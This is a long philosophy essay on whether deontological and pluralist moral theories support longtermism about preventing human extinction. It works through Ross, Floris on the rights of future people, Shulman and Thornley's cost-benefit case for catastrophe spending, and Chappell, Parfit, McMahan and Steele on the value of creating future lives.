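# Deontological and Pluralist Arguments for Longtermism about Existential Risk

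## What constraint-based ethics and longtermism each claim

Longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority of our time. Its defenders put special weight on preventing human extinction, because extinction would cut off a future that could hold vastly more people than are alive today. The usual argument is that a world with that future is a far better outcome than a world without it, so we should try to bring it about. This is nearly enough for consequentialists, who hold that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Deontologists need further argument, because they hold that morality forbids some acts even when those acts would do the most good, and that we owe many of our duties to particular people.

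Philosophers have only recently begun to ask seriously whether deontologists should also be longtermists. In August 2022, the Global Priorities Institute held its *Workshop on Longtermism and Non-Consequentialist Moral Philosophy* (2022) in Oxford. Topics included duties to prevent extinction, the duty not to harm, and contractualism, the view that wrong acts are those forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. In 2025, a philosophy journal published a symposium on the question. One contributor derived a duty to guard against distant threats from an Aristotelian account of what makes a good human being. Another argued that we wrong people by creating them and so owe future generations compensation. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad's *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), a 600-page Oxford collection by supporters and critics, was published the same year.

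### Constraints, permissions and duties to particular people

Deontological theories, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) defines them, judge choices by something other than the states of affairs they bring about. In a stock example, a surgeon could save five patients dying of organ failure by killing one healthy patient and transplanting the organs. Killing the one would leave four more people alive, yet almost everyone condemns it. Deontologists explain this reaction by a side constraint, a moral bar on doing something to a person even when it would bring about a better outcome. The bar holds even when killing one person would prevent two other killings, because the constraint forbids each agent to kill and doesn't require anyone to minimize the number of killings. Deontologists disagree about how firm the constraint is. McNaughton and Rawling (2011),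 in *Deontological ethics*, contrast Roman Catholic moral theology, which traditionally forbids any intentional killing of an innocent person, with deontologists who would override a constraint to avoid a catastrophe.

Many constraints rest on a distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Someone who holds a baby's head under water kills it, while someone who walks past a baby lying face down in a puddle fails to save it, which may be monstrous but is not killing. Critics deny that this difference matters morally. Without it, though, a rescuer who throws a rope to two drowning people, and so cannot throw it to a third, would violate the rule against killing. The distinction matters for extinction because a government that declines to pay for asteroid detection does not kill anyone who later dies in an asteroid impact. The rule against killing therefore gives little guidance on how much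 to spend on preventing extinction and mostly limits the means of preventing it.

Deontologists usually add prerogatives, which are permissions to favour one's own interests or projects over the best outcome. For example, a parent may save her own child even if she could have saved two strangers' children instead. Without prerogatives, people would have to devote all their spare time and money to bringing about the best outcome, and a cause as large as the whole future might take all of it.

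Many of the duties in such a theory are also directed, meaning that one person owes them to another and wrongs that person by breaking them. If Anna breaks a promise to Ben, Ben has a complaint that a bystander does not. The Stanford entry counts this as an advantage of deontology because it explains why certain people have standing to hold a wrongdoer to account. The entry contrasts such duties with duties to bring about states of affairs that no particular person has a right to. Some rights-based versions deny that anyone has a right to aid, so duties to help others need another source.

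### Ross and the plurality of duties

The Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross offered one such source in *The Right and the Good* (1930), which denies that any single feature makes all right acts right. He listed duties to keep promises, repair wrongs one has done, return services, distribute happiness according to merit, benefit others, improve oneself, and not injure anyone. He called these *prima facie* duties. Each counts for or against an act, and what a person ought to do overall depends on how they balance in the particular case. On Ross's account, someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose should break the promise if that is the only way to prevent a serious accident. This is because relieving distress is more of a duty in those circumstances, not because breaking the promise produces more good.

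Ross later folded justice and self-improvement into a general duty to produce as much good as possible, which leaves the five basic duties that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) attributes to him: fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence and beneficence. His scheme has no prerogatives, so one must do the most good one can unless another duty competes with beneficence. He gave no formula for resolving such conflicts, though he thought that some duties, above all the duty not to injure, have more weight from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* also retells his case of a promise to Edward, in which keeping the promise would produce 100 units of good for Edward and breaking it would produce 101 for James. Anyone who thinks we must always maximise the good has to say that the promise should be broken. Ross thought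 that it should be kept unless the difference were much larger, in which case it should be broken.

How far this beneficence reaches is less clear, because Ross described its basis in two ways that have different implications for extinction. He wrote that beneficence rests on there being "other beings in the world whose condition we can make better", which excludes people who are never born. He later called it self-evident that if some things are good in themselves, we have a *prima facie* duty to bring as much of them into existence as possible. He named virtue, knowledge and (with some limits) pleasure. Future lives would contain all of these, so they seem to count on this second formulation, although creating them improves nobody's condition. The two formulations give much the same advice when the same people will exist whatever one does, but they can differ about preventing extinction,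 which affects whether future people exist at all.

### The forms of longtermism

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) gave the most exact statement of the thesis, splitting it into two claims to avoid assuming consequentialism. Axiological strong longtermism, which is about the value of our options, holds that in the most important decisions facing agents today, every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future and delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future. Deontic strong longtermism, which is about what we ought to do, holds that in those same decisions one ought to choose an option that is near-best for the far future, and one that delivers much larger benefits in the far future than in the near future.

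Both claims are narrower than they sound. The far future means the time from about a century from now onward. Options are judged by their prospects, given what the agent can know when deciding, rather than by their actual outcomes. Greaves and MacAskill apply the claims to a society's or an individual's decisions about how to spend money that can go to any cause, and to an individual's choice of career. They claim that the benefits available in the far future are many times larger than near-term benefits, not that near-term benefits are small or that the future should govern every choice.

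*Essays on Longtermism* defines longtermism more loosely, as the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral priorities today. People can accept this moderate longtermism and still think that other things sometimes come first.

The axiological claim does not entail the deontic one. The surgeon's case shows that an act can have the best outcome and still be wrong, and prerogatives can make an act with the best outcome optional. Greaves and MacAskill argue from the first claim to the second by holding that very high stakes create an obligation when no serious constraint applies and the personal sacrifice is comparatively minor. Andreas Mogensen rejects this step in *Staking our future*.

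Much of the argument concerns existential risks, which are threats of human extinction or of some other permanent loss on a comparable scale, such as a permanent tyranny. Extinction is the clearest case because nothing is likely to reverse it. It is also the harder case for a deontologist, because it would leave nobody afterwards to have a complaint, whereas the subjects of a tyranny would have one.

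### The people who would never exist

Deontologists can easily condemn the deaths that extinction involves. Eight billion living people have rights, and anyone who deliberately released a pathogen that killed them all would violate each person's right to life. But a right needs a holder, and if humanity ends this century, the people who would have lived in later centuries will never exist, so none of them is wronged or deprived of anything they were owed. People who will in fact exist may well have rights against us, but it doesn't follow that anyone has a right to be created. A theory made only of rights, and of duties to those who hold them, can therefore account for the wrong of the deaths but not for the absence of later generations, which longtermists consider nearly the whole loss.

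Some philosophers think a theory of rights is correct to leave out the loss of people who will never exist. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway, and an act is wrong only if it wrongs such a person. This view fits with directed duties, since both require that a moral complaint belong to someone. It also matches a common thought about having children, that a couple who decide against a child do nothing bad to the child they would have had. But if everyone now alive made the same decision and lived a long and happy life, the view implies that the end of humanity would be bad only to the extent that the last people suffered from it. Even people who aren't utilitarians can find this hard to accept.

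The non-identity problem is a difficulty for the view even if humanity survives. Who comes to exist depends on which parents meet and when they conceive, and a large policy changes both across a whole population. Suppose a country burns cheap coal for a century. Its citizens in 2200 have worse lives than citizens would have had under a cleaner policy, but under that policy these particular people would never have been born. If their lives are worth living, burning the coal has not made them worse off. Greaves and MacAskill point out that almost all the expected damage from climate change falls on people not yet born, and that any policy against it will change who those people are. They say it would be clearly incorrect to conclude that these people's welfare gives us no obligation to act.

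The climate example counts against a strict person-affecting view, but it gives only limited support to the case for preventing extinction. People will be alive in 2200 under either climate policy, and the choice of policy affects how well they live, whereas extinction would leave nobody alive. A deontologist can accept a reason to prefer better-off future people to worse-off ones and still deny that there is any reason for future people to exist.

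### The two-programme case

A numerical example helps isolate the disagreement. A government can fund one of two programmes. Programme A would certainly save 20,000 living people, while Programme B would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Extinction would kill all 8 billion people now alive. If humanity avoids extinction now, the expected number of future lives is 10^14.

In expectation, Programme B therefore saves 8 × 10^9 × 10^-6 = 8,000 living people and secures 10^14 × 10^-6 = 100 million future lives. Programme A is assumed to have no effect on later generations.

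| | Living people saved, in expectation | Future lives secured, in expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Programme A | 20,000 | 0 |
| Programme B | 8,000 | 100,000,000 |

A is better by 12,000 lives if we count only people alive now, but B is better by a factor of about 5,000 if we count every future life equally with a present one. Neither programme kills or uses anyone, and funding one only means failing to save the people the other would have saved, so no side constraint decides between them and the choice depends on how we count future lives.

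The figure of 10^14 is low for this literature. Greaves and MacAskill reach it by assuming 10 billion lives per century for 10,000 centuries, based on the typical lifespan of a mammalian species, with no space settlement and no conscious machines. Their main estimate is 10^24. A probability of one in a million is small but not outlandish. They compare it to the risk of dying while cycling 35 miles, which seems high enough to make wearing a helmet sensible.

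The example assumes that a government could buy Programme B for the price of Programme A, which may not be true. Greaves and MacAskill put the cost of saving a life with antimalarial bednets at around $4,000, so saving 20,000 lives would cost $80 million. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence would cut the chance of an existential catastrophe by at least one in 100,000. At a constant rate, a cut of one in a million would cost $100 million, which is close to the price of the bednets. But they concede that no hard quantitative evidence guides the AI estimate. Their deliberately conservative figures for pandemic preparedness imply a price of more than $500 billion for the same cut, and with 10^14 future lives such spending does slightly worse per dollar than bednets.

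### Three possible additions

A deontologist who favours Programme B needs to appeal to something besides rights and constraints. One candidate is an impersonal reason, which is a reason to make an outcome better even if no one is owed the improvement and no one ends up better off than they would otherwise have been. If there is such a reason to create people with good lives, the 100 million future lives count in B's favour even if no one has a claim to be born. Those lives would still have to outweigh the claims of the living people whom only A would save.

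Ross's pluralism suggests a duty of beneficence instead, alongside duties of fidelity and non-maleficence, either of which could outweigh it. Whether beneficence favours B depends partly on which of Ross's two formulations one adopts, and partly on whether it requires doing the most good, as Ross thought, or leaves people some choice about whom to help.

Or one might hold that the survival of humanity, and of its knowledge and culture, is valuable in itself, and that we have reason to promote it as far as constraints allow. This value need not grow with the number of future lives, so on this view a one-in-a-million reduction in extinction risk might matter just as much whether 10^14 or 10^24 people would come after us.

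## What rights and directed duties alone say about the far future

Some deontologists try to reach longtermism without any of these additions, by arguing that people who do not exist yet already have rights against us. Floris (2026) sets out one such argument in detail in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*. On his account, someone has moral status if others owe them directed duties or, equivalently, if they have rights. Moral status need not be equal, however. Suppose Tom and Elena are on a sinking boat and a rescuer can take only one of them. Each has a right to rescue, but this alone would not stop the rescuer from favouring Tom. The rescuer has to flip a coin because the two are equals and their rights are equally strong. Floris therefore asks first whether people in the distant future have any moral status now, and then whether it equals ours.

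### Wronging people who do not exist yet

Floris's main example is a choice of climate policy. In it, people today know that climate change will badly affect those living two thousand years from now. They could spend resources on limiting the damage, but they spend them on trivial benefits for themselves. Few would deny that this is wrong. Floris makes the stronger claim that it wrongs those future people, and that it does so when the decision is made. He supposes that a generation living a century from now solves the climate problem, so the damage never arrives. In his view, this lucky rescue does not change the fact that today's people ignored claims they should have taken into account.

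One objection is that nobody can owe a duty to a person who does not yet exist. A common reply is that future people will have rights once they exist, and that we already have duties not to do things that will violate those rights. Someone who buries a bomb with a 150-year timer violates nobody's right to life when he buries it, but he will have violated the rights of the people it kills. On this account, a duty can exist before the right that corresponds to it.

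Floris thinks that defenders of future rights cannot say when the wrong happens. If they say that today's people act wrongly without wronging anyone, since the victims do not exist yet, then future people have no complaint of their own about the decision. If they say that the wrong happens later, when the victims exist and suffer the effects, then it depends on how events turn out, and today's people never wronged anyone if a later generation repairs the climate.

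This objection will persuade only those who already believe that we can wrong people without harming them. If an engineer defuses the bomb after a century, the man who buried it still did something terrible, but it is not obvious that he wronged the people who later picnicked there. It is similarly unclear whether a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has wronged the people he endangered.

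### Expected persons

Floris proposes that people in the distant future have moral status now as "expected persons", meaning persons sufficiently likely to exist, though he does not say how likely is sufficient. He compares them to the dead. If we carry out a dead woman's wishes because they were her wishes, we treat her as a source of claims on us although she no longer exists. Floris uses the comparison only to show that someone can have moral status without existing at present. It is limited because the dead woman, unlike an expected person, was once a definite person with wishes. *Present Rights for Future Generations* makes a related proposal, that right-holders are placeholders, or sets of individuals whose identity or existence may be unknown or not yet settled.

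The non-identity problem threatens this proposal too, because the people who suffer the climate damage would not have existed under the better policy. Floris does not claim to solve the problem fully. He relies on the philosopher Rahul Kumar's idea that what we owe someone depends on the kind of being they are, not on which individual they are. An architect, for example, owes a sound staircase to whoever will use the building, even if her design affects who moves in.

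Campos, in *The Rights of Future Persons Under Attack*, doubts that the same right can exist both before and after its holder is born. Before then, no particular person holds the right, and we have to guess at the interests it protects. Once the holder is alive, she has a will and interests of her own and can demand reparation, but the people who owed her the duty are dead. He concludes that if rights are to support our duties concerning the future, present people must hold those rights.

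### Why Floris gives future people weaker rights

Floris next argues that expected persons have a lower moral status than living persons. He reasons that we care about expected persons only because we care about persons, so the value of being an expected person derives from the value of being a person. He claims that if one thing is valuable for the sake of another, the second is more valuable, other things being equal. For example, an opportunity to teach children in a poor district is valuable because of the teaching it could lead to, and the teaching is worth more. One might object that a suspenseful plot can give a novel its value without being worth more than the novel. Floris answers that the plot is part of what makes the novel good, whereas the novel does not exist for the sake of the plot.

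Floris denies that this amounts to counting people for less because they live later. On his view, people in the distant future have a lower status now, but when they are alive their status will equal ours today. But the climate damage will reach them when they have full status, so one may ask why their lower status today should matter. Floris has to answer that the wrong happens today, when we decide. Defenders of future rights say that it happens when the damage arrives, so they have no similar reason to rank the rights of future people below ours. For people who are going to exist, the account that Floris rejects may therefore support longtermism more strongly than his own.

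Future people's interests can outweigh ours even if future people have lower moral status. Many people think that humans have higher moral status than other animals and still think it worse to cause an animal great pain than to cause a human slight pain. Likewise, severe climate damage to future people outweighs trivial benefits to us. Floris then changes the example so that the same resources would feed living people who cannot meet their basic nutritional needs. If the interests on each side are equally weighty, he says, the living should have priority. He concludes that respecting the rights of distant future people should be a key moral priority, as moderate longtermism holds, but that unequal status is incompatible with strong longtermism.

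The second half of this conclusion needs a further assumption about numbers. Suppose one programme would save 12,000 living people and another would save 100 million people who will certainly be alive in two thousand years. If we may add up their claims, the second programme is better unless each future person's claim counts for less than about one eight-thousandth of a living person's. Floris does not say how much weaker the rights of future people are, or whether larger numbers can make up for the difference. Without a limit on adding up claims, a strong longtermist could accept nearly everything he says about status.

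*The Moral Entitlements of Future Persons* argues that future people today hold binding entitlements that are weaker than rights, similar to the expectancy of a prospective heir in inheritance law. But it finds that these entitlements do not help future people much when they conflict with the rights of current people.

### When nobody comes to exist

Programme B raises a different question from climate policy, because nearly all the lives it secures would otherwise never begin.

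Floris mentions this kind of loss only in his introduction, where he writes that our decisions could determine "the well-being, or even the existence," of distant future persons, and that a large nuclear war would prevent countless people from coming into existence. When he draws out the implications of his theory, he discusses climate policy, not extinction. He names rights to a sustainable environment, to sufficient material resources and to social conditions that allow self-respect, all of which are useful only to someone who exists. He never claims that expected persons have a right to come into existence. His argument for moderate longtermism therefore supports leaving future people a good world, but it does not show that we owe it to them to ensure that they exist.

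One could try to extend Floris's account to extinction. Before a decision that causes extinction, later generations may be quite likely to exist, so they count as expected persons, and Floris holds that we can wrong expected persons however the future unfolds. But preventing their existence would wrong them only if they had a right to exist. If they did, the child of a couple who planned a pregnancy and then changed their minds would seem to have that right too, and few deontologists would say that the couple wrong that child. Floris also distinguishes expected persons from "merely possible persons", who could have existed but did not, or who might exist but will not. After extinction, the missing generations would fit that description, even though they were expected persons before it.

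Floris allows that the status of expected persons might vary with how likely they are to exist. That would create another difficulty, because a high risk of extinction would lower the status of future people, making their claims weakest when humanity is in the most danger.

If rights begin only when people exist, preventing people's existence violates no right of theirs. The man with the bomb could avoid violating anyone's future rights by making sure that nobody was alive when it exploded. Aaron Griffith defends the rights of future people by appealing to eternalism, the view that past, present and future things all exist equally. Eternalism may support the rights of people who will live in 2200, but if humanity ends before then, no such people exist at any time, even on the eternalist view.

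Feinberg's (1974) classic defence of the rights of future generations, *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, initially sets aside the possibility of extinction by assuming that human beings will still exist in five hundred years, and asks what we owe them. Feinberg also argues that only beings who have interests, or can have them, can have rights. This explains why we can have duties concerning the Taj Mahal without owing anything to the building, but it also means that people who never exist because of extinction have a doubtful claim at best.

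In *The Freedom of Future People*, Schmidt (2023) similarly distinguishes two reasons to care about freedom. We can respect people's freedom, for example by not interfering with them and by making sure that each has enough of it, or we can promote freedom by bringing about more of it. Schmidt treats respect as a directed duty and assumes that it gives us no reason to create very free people. Respect gives only a weak reason to reduce the risk of extinction, because people might lose much of their freedom before extinction. Promoting freedom gives a strong reason, because extinction would rule out all the freedom that later people could have had. This result follows from Schmidt's assumptions and does not independently confirm them, but it shows how little respect alone contributes if nobody has a right to exist.

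### What we owe the living

A deontologist can support heavy spending to prevent catastrophes by considering only people alive now. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that the United States should spend far more than it does even if future generations do not matter. They use standard cost-benefit analysis, in which officials estimate how much people would pay to lower their own risk of death and compare this with the cost of lowering it.

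They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Relying mainly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the risk over the next century at 10% from artificial intelligence, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from nuclear war, or at least 17% in all. If the risk is constant over the century, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They propose measures including better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear arms control and research on AI safety. They expect the measures together to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

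A catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so this reduction would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value each life at $7 million, the low end of the range that the US Department of Transportation uses, which gives a total of $1.27 trillion. Applying a 7% annual discount rate for ten years leaves $646 billion, well above the cost. About $517 billion of this benefit would go to Americans who are already alive. They think a reduction of 0.5 points is more realistic, and with less cautious assumptions throughout, the benefits are more than twenty times the costs.

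The estimated reduction in risk is the least well-supported number. Nobody has observed a global catastrophe of this size, and Shulman and Thornley defend the figure of 0.1 percentage points mostly by pointing out how small it is. If the true figure were 0.05, the measures would fail the test under the most cautious assumptions but still pass under the less cautious ones.

A deontologist has less reason than usual to object to cost-benefit analysis here, even though it is not a theory of rights. The cost is about $1,200 per American over the decade, and each person's risk of death falls by about one in 1,800, which is worth nearly $2,000 on the same cautious figures. Those who pay therefore also gain on average, so the government is not, on average, sacrificing some people for others. Schmidt adds a consideration closer to rights, drawing on Maria Paola Ferretti's argument that exposing people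 to a risk makes them less free because it lowers the chance that they can do what they choose. If she is right, a government that reduces catastrophic risk also protects the freedom of its current citizens.

None of this favours Programme B over Programme A, since A saves more living people. The proposed catastrophe measures can be compared with bednets in the same way. Reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at a cost of up to $80,000 each. With a reduction of 0.5 points, the cost would be up to $16,000 each. Both figures are low by the standards of American safety regulation, but Greaves and MacAskill's figure for bednets is around $4,000 per life saved. A government that wanted only to save as many living people as possible would therefore buy bednets first, though one with special duties to its own citizens may still prefer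 the catastrophe measures.

Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that their reasoning does not justify measures that cost more than present people would pay for their own safety. It also gives little support to what they call pure longtermist goods, which improve humanity's long-term prospects but do little for people alive today. Their main example is a refuge in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and later rebuild civilization. They argue that funding the more expensive measures would reduce existential risk only slightly further, because the most promising measures are already justified and each new one leaves less risk for the next to remove. But a slight reduction matters a great deal to anyone who counts future lives fully, since Programme B's one-in-a-million reduction already saves 100 million of them in expectation. Refuges are a harder case for Shulman and Thornley, because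 they expect refuges to reduce existential risk significantly.

In one hypothetical catastrophe, 10,000 people survive in a refuge and later rebuild, while everyone else dies. In another, there is no refuge and everyone dies. If we count only the rights of the living, the second is worse by 10,000 deaths out of 8 billion. Anyone who thinks it far worse must believe that losing all later generations is bad in a way that these deaths do not explain, and perhaps even worse than the 8 billion deaths. In a survey by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, cited by Shulman and Thornley, only 23% of people initially judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today.

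Shulman and Thornley would let such attitudes affect policy by counting what citizens are willing to pay to uphold their moral commitments. An average of $5 from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year, which they consider enough to build extensive refuges. This gives a democratic government a reason to respond to people's concern for later generations, but it does not show that the concern is justified. If citizens had no such concern and would pay nothing, the government would build hardly any refuges, and it would not be violating the rights of the people who never came to exist as a result.

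## Adding impersonal reasons for future lives to exist

An impersonal reason to create people with good lives could explain why extinction would be a loss beyond the deaths it involves. The difficulty is giving this reason some weight without making it as strong as the reason to save a life. For example, deciding to have an extra baby would not make up for failing to rescue a child drowning in a pond.

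A two-part view avoids this result. On this view, we have strong reasons to care about people who exist or will exist whatever we decide, and weaker, impersonal reasons to bring further good lives into existence. Richard Yetter Chappell defends this view in detail in *Rethinking the Asymmetry* (2016).

### Chappell's argument

Chappell argues against the Asymmetry, the claim that we have moral reason to prevent miserable lives but none to create happy ones. Many philosophers treat this as common sense. Chappell thinks they confuse it with the weaker claim that we have more reason to prevent bad lives than to create good ones, which he accepts.

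He asks us to imagine that a colony of flourishing people will pop into existence in a distant, unreachable realm unless you pick and eat a particular apple. He thinks you clearly have good reason to leave the apple alone, and that eating it would plausibly be wrong. The example removes pregnancy, child-rearing and the other burdens that usually come with creating people. You also only have to refrain from something, which makes the case a fair comparison with the duty not to create miserable people.

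That feature limits what the example shows about extinction. Eating the apple prevents people from existing, whereas a government that declines to fund Programme B fails to stop something else from doing so. Chappell treats creating people and not preventing their existence as much the same here. A deontologist who distinguishes between doing and allowing could accept his verdict about the apple and still think the reason to pay for Programme B is much weaker.

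Chappell draws the other half of the view from an example by Melinda Roberts. Ann exists, and her quality of life is close to zero. You can either greatly improve her life for several decades or create another person, Ben, who would have an equally good life for about as long. It seems clear that you should help Ann. Roberts infers that what Ben loses by never existing has no moral significance. Chappell replies that the example shows only that benefits to Ben count for less.

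Chappell considers several explanations of why impersonal reasons to create lives count for less than reasons to help existing people. One is that helping Ann raises average welfare more than creating Ben does, but in a huge population the difference would be negligible, and helping Ann would matter just as much. Another is that Ann is badly off. Chappell tests this by replacing her with Annabelle, who is already very well off, and finds it less clear that Annabelle should come before Ben. He suggests that anyone who still favours Annabelle accepts a principle of partiality towards people who do or will exist independently of the present decision. Either of the last two explanations would favour the people whom Programme A saves, since they already exist and would otherwise die early.

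### The view as a formula

Let *p* be the strength of the reason to save a person for that person's own sake, and *i* the strength of the impersonal reason to want a good life to exist. Saving someone who exists anyway answers to both reasons, with a combined strength of *p* + *i*, while creating someone answers only to *i*. If we set the strength of the case for saving one existing person at 1, a new life counts for *w* = *i* / (*p* + *i*), which lies between 0 and 1. The view then becomes:

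strength of the case for an option = *C* + *w* × *F*

*C* is the number of people whose claims the option meets, and *F* is the number of future lives it makes possible, in expectation. If *w* is 0, new lives have no weight, as on a narrow person-affecting view. If *w* is 1, a new life counts as much as a saved one, as total utilitarians believe. Programme A scores 20,000 and Programme B scores 8,000 + 100,000,000*w*, so even a small *w* could make B score higher. Chappell does not try to settle how much extra weight existing people should get.

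For simplicity, the formula assumes that all claims are equally strong and can be added up, and that all future lives are equally good. It applies only to options that no side constraint rules out, so it does not permit killing Ann to create Ben. Because large policies change who is born, *C* covers mainly people alive now, and *F* covers nearly everyone born later.

Both terms count against a sudden extinction, *C* because 8 billion people die and *wF* because 10^14 lives never begin. Derek Parfit (2017) separates the two terms with an example in his unfinished essay *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. He imagines that everyone chooses a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children, and human history ends when the last of them dies. Nobody dies early or against their will, and everyone gains centuries of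 life, so *C* favours the treatment and only *wF* counts against it. Parfit thought that this choice would probably make things very much worse and would be wrong, and that it would be similarly wrong to increase or ignore existential risks.

### Parfit and McMahan on the benefit of existing

Following Jeff McMahan, Parfit reached this conclusion by holding that people whose lives are worth living receive an existential benefit when someone causes them to exist. He no longer used the word "impersonal", and he called his earlier appeal to impersonal principles to handle the non-identity problem "a bad mistake".

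The usual objection to counting existence as a benefit is that a benefit has to leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been, and never existing would not have been worse for anyone. Parfit replies that a benefit can be good for a person in itself. His example is Sam, who will either have fifty years of suffering or never exist. Creating Sam would be bad for him, even though he would not otherwise have existed to be better off. If existence can harm Sam, Parfit argues, it can also benefit people whose lives are happy. On this view, an outcome is in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, whoever they are. For a deontologist, the reason to provide these benefits is still impersonal, since we owe them to nobody.

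McMahan tentatively suggests that benefits of this kind count for less. Suppose we can either give a future person eighty years of life instead of sixty, or cause someone who will live to eighty to exist instead of a different person who would live to sixty. If we choose the replacement, the person who dies at sixty can complain that extending his life would have given him twenty more years and been worse for nobody, whereas nobody has such a complaint if we extend his life. McMahan's discount therefore depends on the kind of benefit, while Chappell's depends on whether the person will exist anyway.

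McMahan also distinguishes between the benefits of existence as a reason to create someone and as something that offsets the pain every life contains. He thinks it more plausible to discount the benefits only in the first role. If the good things in a life could not offset its pains at all, creating almost anyone would be bad, and preventing extinction would mainly add to the harm.

Parfit rejects any discount in judging how good an outcome is. He uses three possible outcomes:

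| | Tom | Dick | Harry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | lives to 60 | lives to 80 | never exists |
| Outcome 2 | lives to 80 | never exists | lives to 60 |
| Outcome 3 | never exists | lives to 60 | lives to 80 |

We can compare the outcomes in pairs, giving full weight to extra years for someone who exists in both and a weight of *w* to existential benefits. Moving from Outcome 1 to Outcome 2 gives Tom twenty more years. It also replaces Dick's eighty years with Harry's sixty, a loss of 20*w*. The net gain is 20(1 − *w*), which is positive whenever *w* is below 1. By the same calculation, Outcome 3 is better than Outcome 2, and Outcome 1 is better than Outcome 3. Each outcome is worse than one of the others, and Parfit concludes that the three must really be equally good.

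A deontologist can avoid the circularity by treating *w* as a measure of our reasons for action rather than of how good outcomes are. Parfit allows for this in another case, in which Jack is seventy and about to die. We can either give him one more year or cause Jane, who would live to eighty, to exist instead of Sally, who would live to sixty. Parfit finds it fairly plausible that we ought to save Jack even though this makes the outcome worse, much as we ought to save our own child even if more children die elsewhere.

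What we ought to do can depend on which options we have. If only Outcomes 1 and 2 are available, Tom will exist either way, so his interests get extra weight. If all three are available, no one exists in every outcome, so Chappell's principle gives no one's interests extra weight and the outcomes tie. But Parfit warns that if every generation chooses smaller benefits for the living over larger ones for later people, the generations "might together wreck the Earth".

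### More people or better-off people

Two of Parfit's examples separate a reason to create more people from a reason to prefer better-off ones. Clare can conceive a child now who will live to forty, or wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. Any child of Sarah's would live to forty, so her only alternative is to have no child. Most people think she may have the child, and they can think this without deciding whether the child's existence would make the world better.

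Many philosophers accept that there is a reason in Clare's case but deny that there is any general reason to create happy people. *Person-affecting utilitarianism* defends a version of utilitarianism restricted to choices in which the number of people stays the same. Aaron holds that we have moral reasons to prevent what is bad but none to promote what is good. On this view, we should still create the better of two lives because unfulfilled potential is a misfortune. In *Conditional Reasons and the Procreation Asymmetry*, Johann Frick compares having children to making promises. He argues that our reasons to give people well-being depend on their existing, so they are not reasons to create people, just as a reason to keep promises is not a reason to make more of them.

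If one of these positions is right, a deontologist could support large sacrifices to prevent a permanent tyranny, because later people will exist and their lives could go better or worse. But *w* would be 0 for the lives that Programme B makes possible. This deontologist would be a longtermist about the quality of the future, without a special concern to prevent extinction.

McMahan doubts that one can accept only the reason in Clare's case. Jonathan Glover remarked that a policy of picking the best apples does not commit anyone to picking as many as possible. McMahan agrees but adds that someone with no reason to pick apples would have no reason to pick good ones.

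He also gives a more formal argument. Suppose that a life of eighty good years is better than a different person's life of sixty good years, and that creating nobody is no worse than creating someone who has eighty good years. It then seems to follow that creating someone who has sixty good years is worse than creating nobody, which is absurd.

This argument works only if "no worse" means "at least as good". Someone can instead say that creating a happy person and creating nobody are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better but they are not exactly equal. An eighty-year life can then be better than a sixty-year one even though neither life is better or worse than creating nobody.

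### Whether adding lives is neutral

Incommensurability makes precise the view that adding happy people is morally neutral. The philosopher Kieran Setiya has argued against longtermism that, if this view is right, small risks of extinction do not outweigh everything else. Steele (2022), in *Neutrality about creating good lives*, argues that neutrality is a weaker defense against longtermism than Setiya supposes.

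Her example starts with two people at welfare levels 3 and 4, then adds a third at level 1. If adding people is neutral, the result is no worse than the start. Moving all three to level 3 is then plausibly an improvement, because the total rises from 8 to 9 and everyone is equal. The final outcome therefore cannot be worse than the original one, which means the added life has made up for one original person's fall from 4 to 3.

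Gains can disappear in the same way. If two people are at level 3, adding a third at level 3 is again neutral. Changing the three people's levels to 3, 4 and 1 then makes things worse, so the final outcome cannot be better than the original, even though one of the original people has risen from 3 to 4. John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy".

Setiya thinks that most people see a bigger gap between world peace and the death of 99% of humanity than between the death of 99% and extinction. Steele agrees that neutrality avoids a large gap between the last two, because it makes them plausibly incommensurable. But neutrality also makes world peace and extinction plausibly incommensurable, even though peace would be far better for people now alive and would add people with excellent lives. Steele finds this arguably the most disturbing consequence of neutrality. How often this happens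 depends on how one compares populations of the same size, and some versions of neutrality are less greedy than others.

Leaving aside complications about risk, one such version implies that Programme B is neither better nor worse than Programme A. The future lives under B can offset the 12,000 additional living people whom A would save, but they cannot make B better. This falls short of longtermism, since a deontologist who cannot rank the outcomes may choose A because of the claims of those 12,000 people. Steele's argument undermines the use of neutrality to ignore future lives when comparing outcomes, but it gives no positive reason to create them. She concludes that critics of longtermism would do better to challenge its empirical assumptions about what our choices can achieve.

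### Whether a world without us would be worse

The formula also assumes that future lives count in favour of survival, which some theories of population ethics deny. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen (2023) points out that billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly and too soon, so the deaths cannot be all that makes extinction bad. He later condensed his discussion of population theories into a chapter, *Would a world without us be worse?*, for the collection edited by Greaves and colleagues.

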